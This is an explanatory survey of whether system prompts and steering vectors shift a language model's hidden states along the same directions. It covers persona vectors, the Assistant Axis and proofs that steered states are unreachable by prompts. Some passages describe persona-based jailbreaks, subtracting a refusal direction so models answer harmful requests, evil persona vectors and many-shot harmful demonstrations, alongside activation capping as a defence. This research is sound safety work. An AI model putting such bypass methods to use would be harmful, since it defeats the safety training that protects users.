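# Whether prompts and steering vectors move a language model's hidden states along the same directions

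## Hidden states, prompts and steering vectors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Two common ways to change its behaviour without retraining it are prompting and steering. Prompting adds text to the model's input, called the prompt. The added text might be an instruction such as "be blunt" or a few worked examples of a task. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the intermediate results it computes as it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, and distinguishes the three by what they change: fine-tuning changes the model's weights, prompting changes its input, and steering changes its activations.

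A model instructed to flatter and a model steered towards flattery may produce similar text even if their hidden states differ. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, give one reason this difference matters. Safety researchers often use steering to show how easily a model's safety training can be overcome, but most users can only type prompts. If steering produces hidden states that no prompt could produce, a successful steering attack is weak evidence that a prompt could do the same. Most direct comparisons of the two methods date from 2025 and 2026 and use open-weight models (models that anyone can download and inspect) with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

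### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The list for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

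A hidden state is a list of numbers. The list has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, the model used in some of the early steering experiments, and can have tens of thousands in large models. We can treat it as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, so that a change to the hidden state has a direction and a length.

A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It adds to it. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the arithmetic is simply:

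hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Steering can work because a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer enters the same sum, and all later layers can read it.

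After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

### How an instruction reaches a later token

The MLP works on each position separately. Only attention heads carry information from one token to another, so an instruction at the start of a conversation can affect later words only through them.

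*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what an attention head computes. The head derives three shorter vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones (the architecture masks later tokens), which gives one score per token. It turns these scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. After one more linear step, it adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

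If a prompt begins "You are a sarcastic assistant", the word "sarcastic" can change the hidden state at the tenth word of the reply in two ways. An attention head can attend to the instruction directly, or to a token in between that already carries information from it. How much of that information reaches the tenth word depends on how well its query matches the keys of earlier tokens. This match differs from token to token, so a prompt need not affect every word of a reply equally.

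### The prompt-induced shift

Measuring what a prompt does to hidden states has an obvious difficulty. With the instruction in place the model writes different words, and different words have different hidden states anyway. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, get round this by holding the words fixed. They let the model answer with the steering instruction in the prompt and save the response. They then run that same response through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it, and subtract:

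prompt-induced shift = hidden state with the extra prompt text − hidden state of the same token without it

Each token has one such shift at each layer, so a 200-token reply in a 28-layer model has 5,600 shifts. Each shift is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the hidden state.

By the middle of a sarcastic reply, the earlier sarcastic words push the later ones towards sarcasm in both runs. The subtraction removes this effect and leaves only what the instruction contributes beyond the visible reply. The shift accumulates across layers, so at layer 16, for example, it contains everything that layers 1 to 16 have done with the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte define a second, local version that isolates one layer's contribution, but "prompt-induced shift" normally means the accumulated one.

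When the extra text consists of demonstrations (worked input-output examples), researchers often look at a single position, the last token before the answer. They also choose a different baseline. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares a prompt containing correct English-Spanish pairs with one containing the same words wrongly paired ("dog" with "gato", "cat" with "perro"). The wrong pairing removes the task but keeps the prompt's vocabulary and length. A shift measured against that baseline will usually differ from one measured against a prompt with no examples, so when two papers report shifts of different sizes, their baselines may be the reason.

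### Steering vectors

The standard steering formula is

h′ = h + αv

where h is a hidden state, v is the steering vector, α is the steering coefficient and h′ is the state that the rest of the network goes on to use. In constant steering, by far the most common form, the experimenter adds the same αv at every chosen token.

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described an early method for making steering vectors from prompts. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the hidden states while the model processed an unrelated prompt. In GPT-2-XL, adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.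 They found the layer and the coefficient by trying many values.

Most later work replaces the single pair of prompts with a difference in means:

v = average hidden state over examples that show the behaviour − average over examples that do not

One well-known example is the *refusal direction*, which separates a model's hidden states on requests it refuses from those on requests it answers. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that switches refusal on or off may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

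*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) follows the usual procedure. It computes the difference in means at layer 40, scales it to length 1 to get v, adds αv at every token, and uses a run with α = 0 as the control. Scaling v to length 1 makes α the length of the added vector. Without scaling, that length is α times the length of v, so a coefficient of 5 may be a far stronger intervention in one paper than in another. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that the right strength also varies substantially from concept to concept and from prompt to prompt.

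Experimenters also choose which hidden states to average. According to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), they commonly use the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, or the answer alone, and take either the last token's hidden state or the mean over all tokens. Persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits or roles, usually come from answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote five system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) for each of 275 roles, such as jester or oracle, and asked the model 240 questions under each prompt. They kept the replies in which the model played the role and averaged the hidden states over the reply tokens.

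The prompt is used to compute the persona vector, so the vector will resemble the effect of a persona prompt to some extent. The resemblance may not be close, though, because the jester's replies and the default replies use different words. The average therefore also reflects what the model wrote, which the prompt-induced shift leaves out.

Function vectors are built from a small, selected set of attention heads. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct demonstrations. They then inserted these averages, one head at a time, into prompts with shuffled demonstrations and picked the heads that did most to restore the right answer. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adding a vector built from ten of the 448 heads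 to prompts with no demonstrations raised average accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

A prompt changes a token's hidden state from h to h + s, where s is the shift the prompt causes at that token. Steering changes it to h + αv. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore treat prompting as a kind of steering that the model carries out on itself. Stated this way, the claim is true by definition, because any change to a hidden state can be written as adding a vector. The empirical question is how similar s is to αv.

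### Comparing two vectors

Researchers mostly use two measures to check whether a prompt shifts hidden states in the same direction as a steering vector. The projection of the shift onto the steering vector is the distance the shift extends along the vector's direction. The cosine similarity is that projection divided by the length of the shift. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction), and it doesn't depend on the length of either vector.

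If a prompt shifts a hidden state by a distance of 10, and the shift has a cosine of 0.25 with a steering vector, then the part of the shift along the steering vector has length 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The part at right angles to it has length √(10² − 2.5²), or about 9.7, so most of the shift is in directions that the steering vector doesn't change. A cosine of 0.25 may still be much larger than chance would produce, because two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. We can't tell from these lengths alone which part of the shift produces the behaviour.

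### Patching, features and circuits

Finding out what later layers do with a change requires an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that state was enough to produce the difference between the answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes copying from a working run into a broken one, which finds what restores a behaviour, from copying the other way, which finds what breaks it.

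A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, and many have a readable meaning, such as a topic or a tone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a feature as only a candidate until an experiment shows that it affects behaviour as its label suggests.

A circuit is the set of attention heads, other components and connections that together carry out a particular computation. A finding of "the same circuit" can be weaker than it sounds, because circuits for different tasks can also share most of their components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the components were whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the tasks' circuits overlapped in this way, and disabling a task's own circuit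 reduced performance on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit.

### Three questions and three answers

People who ask whether prompting and steering do the same thing inside a model may be asking whether the two changes point in the same direction, whether they have the same size and spread across tokens and layers, or whether later layers use them in the same way. One of these can be true without the others. A steering vector could be parallel to the average shift caused by a prompt but twenty times as long. Even if it matched that average in both direction and length, it could shift every token's hidden state equally while the prompt shifts a few strongly. Two changes could also start in different directions but lead to the same computation in later layers.

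Shih and colleagues compared two internal edits, neither of them a prompt, that had similar effects on a model's output but changed its hidden states in largely different directions. They trained the model to keep track of a changing state and located a small set of directions, a "register", in which it stored one bit of that state. When they flipped the bit there, the model continued from the edited value on 80% of test items. Adding a function vector, at the strength that worked best in training, produced the target next state on 64% of held-out items. The median cosine between the two changes was 0.254. The function vector's change was 2.19 times as large as the register edit's, and most of the function vector's change lay outside the register. Later layers may still have turned one change into the other, so separate experiments are needed to test how the model uses them later.

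Researchers have proposed three broad accounts of how prompts and steering vectors move hidden states. The first is that both act along one shared direction, so a system prompt for a persona moves hidden states the same way as a vector for that persona. Mishra and colleagues hold that steering produces states that, almost surely, no prompt can reach. Heyman and Vandeputte describe prompting as steering applied unevenly, strongly to some tokens and barely to others.

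These claims can be true together. Uneven shifts in hidden states can still share a direction, and a proof that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state doesn't establish how close a prompt can come.

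## The view that both act along one shared direction

On this view, a model represents a trait such as sarcasm, or a role such as pirate, as a direction in the space of its hidden states. The further a hidden state extends along the sarcasm direction, the more sarcastic the reply. A system prompt that asks for sarcasm moves the hidden states along this direction, and adding a steering vector moves them the same way directly. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, conclude from experiments on altruism that prompts shift a model's persona in ways that persona vectors can detect and amplify. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express a similar idea in terms of probability. They propose that prompts and steering both shift the model's belief in a latent concept, such as a particular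 persona.

If this view is right, researchers should be able to tell from the hidden states what the model was prompted to do, and to strengthen or undo the prompt's effect by adding or subtracting the vector. They have tried both, mostly with persona vectors.

### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues published the standard method in 2025, and most later studies follow it with small changes. The experimenter gives a language model a description of a trait and has it write pairs of opposite system prompts. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used five pairs per trait. For empathy, one prompt told the model to respond with deep understanding and genuine care, and its opposite told it to focus on facts and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. They also generated 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Their target model,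 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responded to each situation under each of the ten prompts, producing 400 replies.

Some replies don't do what their system prompt asks, so a second language model, the judge, scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept replies to positive prompts that scored above 50 and replies to negative prompts that scored below 50. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also filter for coherence, because they extract vectors from a model at many points in its training and it can barely write at the earliest ones.

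The experimenter then averages the hidden states over the tokens of each kept reply and subtracts the mean for the negative replies from the mean for the positive ones. This gives a candidate vector at every layer, and the experimenter must choose one. Sun and Zhang use layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B, while *Persona Matters* (2026) steers at about half of each model's depth, citing earlier studies in which middle layers worked best.

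Finally, the experimenter adds αv while the model answers questions that weren't used to extract v. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) holds out half of its 40 questions for this test. On those questions, the judge's score for "outgoing" was 45.4 without steering, 85.0 at α = 1, 97.7 at α = 2 and 23.2 at α = −1. Other traits hardly changed. "Dependable" started at 93.5, which left little room for an increase, and "self-interested", which conflicts with safety training, rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at α = 2.

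The recipe only works if the prompt elicits the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits in two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil replies when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so they had no positive replies to average. When they added an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant to the original model, the trait appeared. The remaining refusals were in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Someone who holds the shared-direction view can say that the model has an evil direction but a plain prompt fails to move its hidden states along it.

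### Where prompted roles fall on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues made the largest map of prompted personas. They collected 1,200 replies for each of 275 roles in three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge separated the replies in which the model fully took on the role from those in which it showed some of the role's attributes but still called itself an AI. For each role, they computed a separate vector for each of these groups that had at least ten replies, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They also collected 1,200 replies from the model in its default persona, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

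Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors to find the directions along which they vary most. The first component had roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. It was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' similarities to it correlating at more than 0.92 between any two models. On this component, the default Assistant fell within 3% of one end of the range. On the other nine components they checked, it was at least 27% of the way from either end.

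They then defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average hidden state of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. A system prompt that assigns a role thus moves the model's hidden states away from the Assistant end of the axis, slightly for a consultant and much further for a ghost.

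The steering test used 50 roles close to the Assistant end of the axis, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, a model told to be a lawyer typically offered legal advice but still said it was a language model. Steering away from the Assistant made Qwen, Llama and Gemma all more likely to take on a new identity. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. With steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it said it was called C-17 and prayed to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also wrote mystical, theatrical prose when steered strongly.

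The shared-direction view predicts the moderate result, since the vector seems to move the model further in the direction that the system prompt had already moved it. The extreme result fits less well. The role prompt didn't specify a mystic, so a large enough step along the axis moves the model somewhere the prompt wasn't moving it.

### Reading a trait from the end of a system prompt

Karny and colleagues wanted to predict a chatbot's personality before it had written anything. They took the hidden state a at the last token of a system prompt and projected it onto the persona vector v:

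persona score = (a · v) / |v|

To check the persona score, the researchers had Claude Haiku write system prompts meant to express each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They then fitted a straight line to the persona scores against the requested levels. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination.

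Karny and colleagues attribute the failure on hallucination to the trait itself. A model can be formal on request, but whether it invents facts depends on the question, and hallucination is hard to elicit consistently. They add that safety training may have led the model to refuse more of the extraction prompts for such traits, leaving fewer replies to average. Both explanations are plausible, and either would be a problem for a user who wants a warning about hallucination more than one about formality.

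Even the better figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest average R² on these same prompts. The scores also depended on things other than the trait. Shorter prompts got larger scores than longer ones with equivalent content, though this is less of a problem in the regression, where all the prompts were meant to be three sentences long. Prompts without proper punctuation gave unstable scores. Most importantly, the regression uses the level that Haiku was told to write for, rather than a measurement of how empathetic or toxic the chatbot then was.

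The same gap affects their user study, in which 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. The predictions differed from the persona scores on eleven of fifteen traits. People may be bad at anticipating what their prompts will do, or the persona scores may sometimes be wrong.

### The agreement that the method builds in

A persona vector comes from prompts, so it's no surprise that prompts move hidden states along it. This objection can be made exact. Suppose that n prompts shift the hidden state by s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and that v is the mean of these shifts. Then the average projection of the shifts onto v is

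(1/n) Σ (sᵢ · v) / |v| = (v · v) / |v| = |v|

The average projection equals the length of v whatever the shifts are. They need not have anything in common.

If 100 prompts shift a model's hidden states in unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and each shift has length 1, the mean of the shifts will have a length of about 0.1. If that mean is used as the steering vector, the shifts will have an average cosine of about 0.1 with it. Two unrelated vectors in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. The shifts would therefore seem to align with the steering vector about six times better than chance, even though they share no direction.

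A real persona vector also reflects the wording of the replies, so it isn't exactly a mean of prompt-induced shifts. The argument still holds, because the average projection onto v is higher for the positive replies than for the negative ones by |v|, whatever made the two groups differ. A graph in which the extraction prompts separate neatly along v therefore adds nothing to the definition of v.

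Part of the Assistant Axis result also follows from how the axis was defined. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average fully played role from the default Assistant to get the axis, so the default Assistant must lie further along it than that average. However, they computed the principal component, the direction along which roles vary most, from the role vectors and only afterwards looked at where the default Assistant fell. The calculation did not guarantee that the Assistant would fall at the very end of this component, or that consultants would be near it and ghosts far away.

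### New prompts

One way to answer the objection is to measure projections on prompts that didn't contribute to v, as Karny and colleagues did with their graded prompts. They also used different token positions. They computed the persona vectors from the tokens of replies but took the scores from the last token of a system prompt, before any reply existed, so the scores can't simply reflect empathetic or toxic words that the model had already written. However, Haiku wrote both the extraction prompts and the graded ones, so the two sets may share phrases.

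Sun and Zhang extracted their altruism vector from replies to 50 moral dilemmas, then measured projections onto it while the model played six economic games. In one of them, the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Prompts that encouraged altruism led to larger projections than prompts that encouraged self-interest. The questions were new, but the instructions were of the same kind as before. The projections were averages over the model's replies, so some of the difference may come from the generous wording of those replies and not directly from the instruction.

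Lu and colleagues have evidence that ordinary text, which looks nothing like their role prompts, also moves hidden states along the axis fairly predictably. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and gave the target model no system prompt. The target model's hidden states stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted the next reply's projection onto the axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77.

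### Adding, removing and opposing the movement

Projections alone can't show that a direction affects a model's behaviour. A hidden state might extend along v as a side effect of whatever produces the behaviour. Steering on held-out questions partly addresses this problem. Sun and Zhang found that the model gave away $15 on average in the Dictator Game without steering and up to $55 with a steering coefficient of 3. Moving the hidden state along v is therefore enough to change the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that an altruistic prompt works by moving it along v.

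A better test keeps the prompt and removes the movement along v that it causes. Lu and colleagues come close to this with activation capping, which sets a floor for a hidden state's projection onto the Assistant Axis, at about the default Assistant's average value. If the projection is below the floor, capping adds just enough of the axis to raise it to the floor, and otherwise it leaves the hidden state unchanged. They applied this to 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that assigns the model a character likely to answer it. Without capping, these persona-based jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question alone. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following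 and emotional intelligence.

This is the best evidence for the shared-direction view, because the jailbreak prompts weren't used to build the axis, yet undoing the shift they caused along it removed much of their effect. It isn't conclusive, since about 40% of the harmful replies remained. Pushing a model back towards its default might also reduce harmful replies even if the jailbreak had worked mainly through other directions.

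Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got a result that suggests the opposite. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and scored each character on the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). They then put the characters' descriptions of themselves into system prompts and used linear regression to find, for each trait, the direction in the hidden states that best predicted the score.

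Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose as fitting its persona, from "I don't talk a lot" to "I am the life of the party". But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering towards either extraversion or introversion had no observable effect at any strength tested. If the prompt and the vector simply added up along one line, steering towards introversion should have cancelled at least some of the description's effect.

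The explanation may simply be that the description had a larger effect than the vector. Frising and Balcells kept the vector's coefficient between −0.4 and 0.4 because the model produced gibberish beyond that range. They also added the vector only at the last token of the input, while every later token could attend to the description in the prompt.

They also fitted the regression to hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The resulting directions cleanly separated adjectives that go with a trait from adjectives that go against it, including adjectives left out of the fit, but steering with these directions didn't work reliably. Steering worked best with directions fitted to hidden states averaged over the whole prompt. A direction can therefore be good for reading a trait from a prompt but poor for producing it, so a high persona score on its own is weak evidence that steering along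 the same vector would do what the prompt does.

### Vectors that don't come from prompts

The objection about built-in agreement no longer applies if the steering vector and the prompt's direction come from separate sources. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, ran a test of this kind on Gemma-3-4B-IT. They first recorded the model's hidden states on a set of neutral prompts, with no system prompt and then with one that assigned a persona (a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, an assembly robot or a dog called Poppy). The difference between the mean hidden states gave them an axis from the Assistant towards the personas.

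Each steering vector was the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature, which comes from the autoencoder's training and not from contrasting prompts. Most of the evidence comes from eleven features that make text more literary. Suppressing them brings back the Assistant. For example, when one of them is suppressed, a model that is supposed to be a character starts to comment on how it would play that character. Adding any of the eleven moved the hidden states in later layers towards the personas, and subtracting it moved them towards the Assistant.

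An added vector that points partly along an axis automatically moves the hidden state along it. Danilov and colleagues estimated this passive contribution from randomly chosen features and removed it. The remaining gap between adding and subtracting the vector was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations, measured against the random features, at the layer where each feature had its largest effect. So the later layers themselves turned the added vector into movement along the prompts' axis, and the vector didn't have to point along that axis when it was added.

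They had picked these eleven features because suppressing them brought out the Assistant in the text, so some movement towards the Assistant in the hidden states was to be expected. They also tested four features that promote the Assistant and whose suppression makes text more literary, and the pattern was weaker and less consistent for these. They use their axis only for measurement and don't claim that it is the one direction separating the Assistant from its personas.

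The strongest evidence against a shared direction also comes from vectors with an independent source. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, divided empathy into three parts that psychologists and annotators can score separately: acknowledging a person's feelings, showing understanding of their situation, and asking them to say more. They built a vector for each part from human-annotated conversations between people seeking and offering support, using 100 replies that showed the part and 100 that didn't. Adding each vector at layer 15 raised the corresponding score in all three models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

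They then tried system prompts of the form "You are a …" with different personas, and compared each with "You are a person". The personas changed the empathy scores substantially, but the three empathy vectors together accounted for only about 3% of the squared length of the average shift that the personas caused.

A 3% share of the squared length corresponds to about 17% of the length, since √0.03 ≈ 0.17. The 3% is also around 40 times what three random directions would capture in a space of some 4,000 dimensions. A persona affects vocabulary, topics and self-description as well as empathy, so there is no reason to expect the empathy vectors to account for most of the shift. But if the shared-direction view is right, a persona that raises the empathy score a lot should also move the hidden states substantially along the empathy vectors. Ha and colleagues found large changes in the scores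 without comparable movement along the vectors.

This contrasts sharply with Karny and colleagues, whose persona scores tracked requested empathy well. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and measures. Karny and colleagues also extracted their empathy vector from system prompts that asked for empathy and tested it on other prompts of the same kind. Ha and colleagues extracted theirs from human conversations and tested it on personas, most of which affect empathy only indirectly. Prompts and vectors may agree mainly when the prompts resemble those used to extract the vector.

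Results from Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that even the phrase "the evil direction" is imprecise. They extracted three evil vectors from OLMo-3-7B, one from descriptions of a malicious character, one from dialogues in which he speaks, and one from stories. Each vector made the model more evil, including on test questions in the other two formats, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. The dialogue vector, for example, produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism.

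A defender of the view can answer that the three vectors share a common component. If each had a cosine of 0.7 with some central evil direction and nothing else in common with the others, any two of them would have a cosine of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, consistent with a value just under 0.5. A prompt and a steering vector could then both act along the central direction, even though about half of each one's squared length lay in other directions. No one has yet shown that this shared component, rather than the remainder, makes the model evil.

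### Opposites and degrees

A direction that measures the degree of a trait should rank a slightly formal prompt below a fairly formal one, as well as separate a kind prompt from a cruel one. The regressions by Karny and colleagues cover five levels and reach an R² of up to 0.90, but they don't establish this, because a straight line can fit well even if the scores hardly distinguish neighbouring levels. Suppose that prompts at levels 1 and 2 all score 0, prompts at level 3 score 0.5, and prompts at levels 4 and 5 all score 1. The best line through these points has an R² of exactly 0.90. Showing that the projection measures degrees would require comparing prompts at adjacent levels, and preferably checking their scores against the model's resulting behaviour.

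To capture gradations, Frising and Balcells fitted their directions to continuous scores. But when they tested the directions on new adjectives, they looked at whether the directions separated opposites.

Other results look more like an on/off signal than a graded one. One of the features that Danilov and colleagues steered was active in 7.7% of the Assistant's samples and in 91% to 100% of each persona's. When active, it had similar strength for the Assistant and the personas. Such a feature indicates that the model is playing a character, but not how deeply. Sun and Zhang found that their altruism vector separated altruistic prompts from the rest but gave similar projections for selfish prompts and for no instruction. The model may be selfish by default, or selfishness may lie in a different direction from the reverse of altruism. Their steering results favour the second explanation, because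 the model began to offer more money again in two of the games when coefficients were below −2.

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of projections with later behaviour. They had Qwen, Llama and Gemma answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then asked a harmful one. The projection of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the second question at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely preceded harmful answers, but further from that end the projection was much less informative about whether harmful answers would follow. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the difference between them must lie in directions other than the axis.

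## The view that steering produces states no prompt can reach

Mishra and colleagues ask whether any text could bring an unsteered model to the same hidden state that steering produces, matching the whole state and not only its direction. They prove that almost surely no text could, and conclude that steering and prompting are different mechanisms even when they lead to similar replies.

A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The function from prompts to hidden states can't be surjective, because there are too few prompts to fill a continuous space. The hard part is proving that steered states are among the points that no prompt reaches.

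### The proof

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows some 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens. Each prompt produces only one hidden state at a given layer and token position, so the states that prompts can reach are isolated points with zero total volume. The volume would still be zero with no limit on prompt length, because the prompts would be countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a countable set of points has no volume. A state picked at random therefore has zero probability of being one that a prompt can produce.

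But a steering vector comes from the same model's hidden states, so a steered state isn't picked at random and can exactly match a state that a prompt produces. For example, if v is the hidden state for "Love" minus the hidden state for "Hate", adding v to the "Hate" state gives exactly the "Love" state. Mishra and colleagues therefore need a separate argument for difference-in-means vectors, and they require at least two prompts on each side of the difference.

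The argument is adapted from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. It holds the prompts fixed and treats the model's weights as the variables. Hidden states are a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that the function equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, sin x is zero at isolated points but can't be zero along a whole stretch of the line.

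Mishra and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between a prompted state and a steered one:

g(θ) = |h′(θ) − (h(θ) + v(θ))|²

Here θ stands for the weights, h′ for the state that a candidate prompt produces, and h + v for the steered state on the original prompt. Since v is a difference between averages of the model's own states, it is a real-analytic function of the weights too, and so is g. One set of weights for which the two states differ is enough to show that g isn't zero everywhere. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights by hand for each way the two prompts can differ. If the tokens they compare are at different positions, for example, they set all the weights to zero except those that encode position.

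A match therefore occurs only for a set of weights with no volume. Training starts from random weights, which fall in that set with probability zero, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this probability stays zero after a finite number of steps of gradient descent (the standard training procedure). Each candidate prompt thus has zero probability of a match, and adding these probabilities together still gives zero.

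An experimenter can force a match at one token by using the exact difference between two prompts' hidden states as the steering vector. Mishra and colleagues prove in their last theorem that if the experimenter keeps adding this vector, the match almost surely fails at the next token, because it would hold only if the difference between the two runs' states there were exactly the same vector.

The proof assumes that no position has the same token in every prompt of a contrast set. Strictly, this assumption fails for chat models, because their templates start every prompt with the same tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, since it only needs one set of weights without a match. The theorem also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. This seems to matter little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about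 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pairs. They also found none in models with weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits.

### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states the prompt produced. At the first position, SipIt runs the model on one vocabulary token after another until the resulting hidden state matches the given one. It keeps that token and moves on to the next position. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so SipIt can find the tokens in order without trying every possible combination.

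Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on small chat versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered each model either by subtracting a refusal direction, so that it answered harmful requests, or by adding an "evil" persona vector, and they used ten prompts for each method. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered states in all three models. With the steered states, it failed at the first token for every prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced a state close enough to count as a match.

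Taking the nearest token at each position, instead of requiring a match, usually recovered the original prompt exactly and otherwise gave a prompt with minor differences. The model responded to these prompts as it does without steering. Stronger steering of Llama didn't make the states resemble those of other tokens.

Mishra and colleagues take this to mean that steering shifts hidden states in unnatural ways that no other prompt can imitate. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. SipIt still returns the original prompt from disturbed hidden states, as long as each disturbance is less than half the smallest gap between the states of two candidate tokens. Random noise of that size would thus give the same result as steering.

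With a larger disturbance, the result depends on its direction. Suppose steering adds a vector of length 10, and another token's state is 15 away from the original state. The other token becomes the nearest only if the cosine between the steering vector and the direction towards that token's state is above 0.75. Replacing one word of a question is unlikely to move a hidden state so precisely towards "evil".

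SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so it does not test adding an instruction before the question, as someone who wanted an evil reply would do.

### Longer prompts

In their second experiment, Mishra and colleagues allowed longer prompts, with between 1 and 64 demonstrations before a harmful request. Each demonstration was another harmful request followed by the steered model's answer to it. They then measured the distance between the hidden states this prompt produced and the steered states, at the tokens of the final request and its steered reply.

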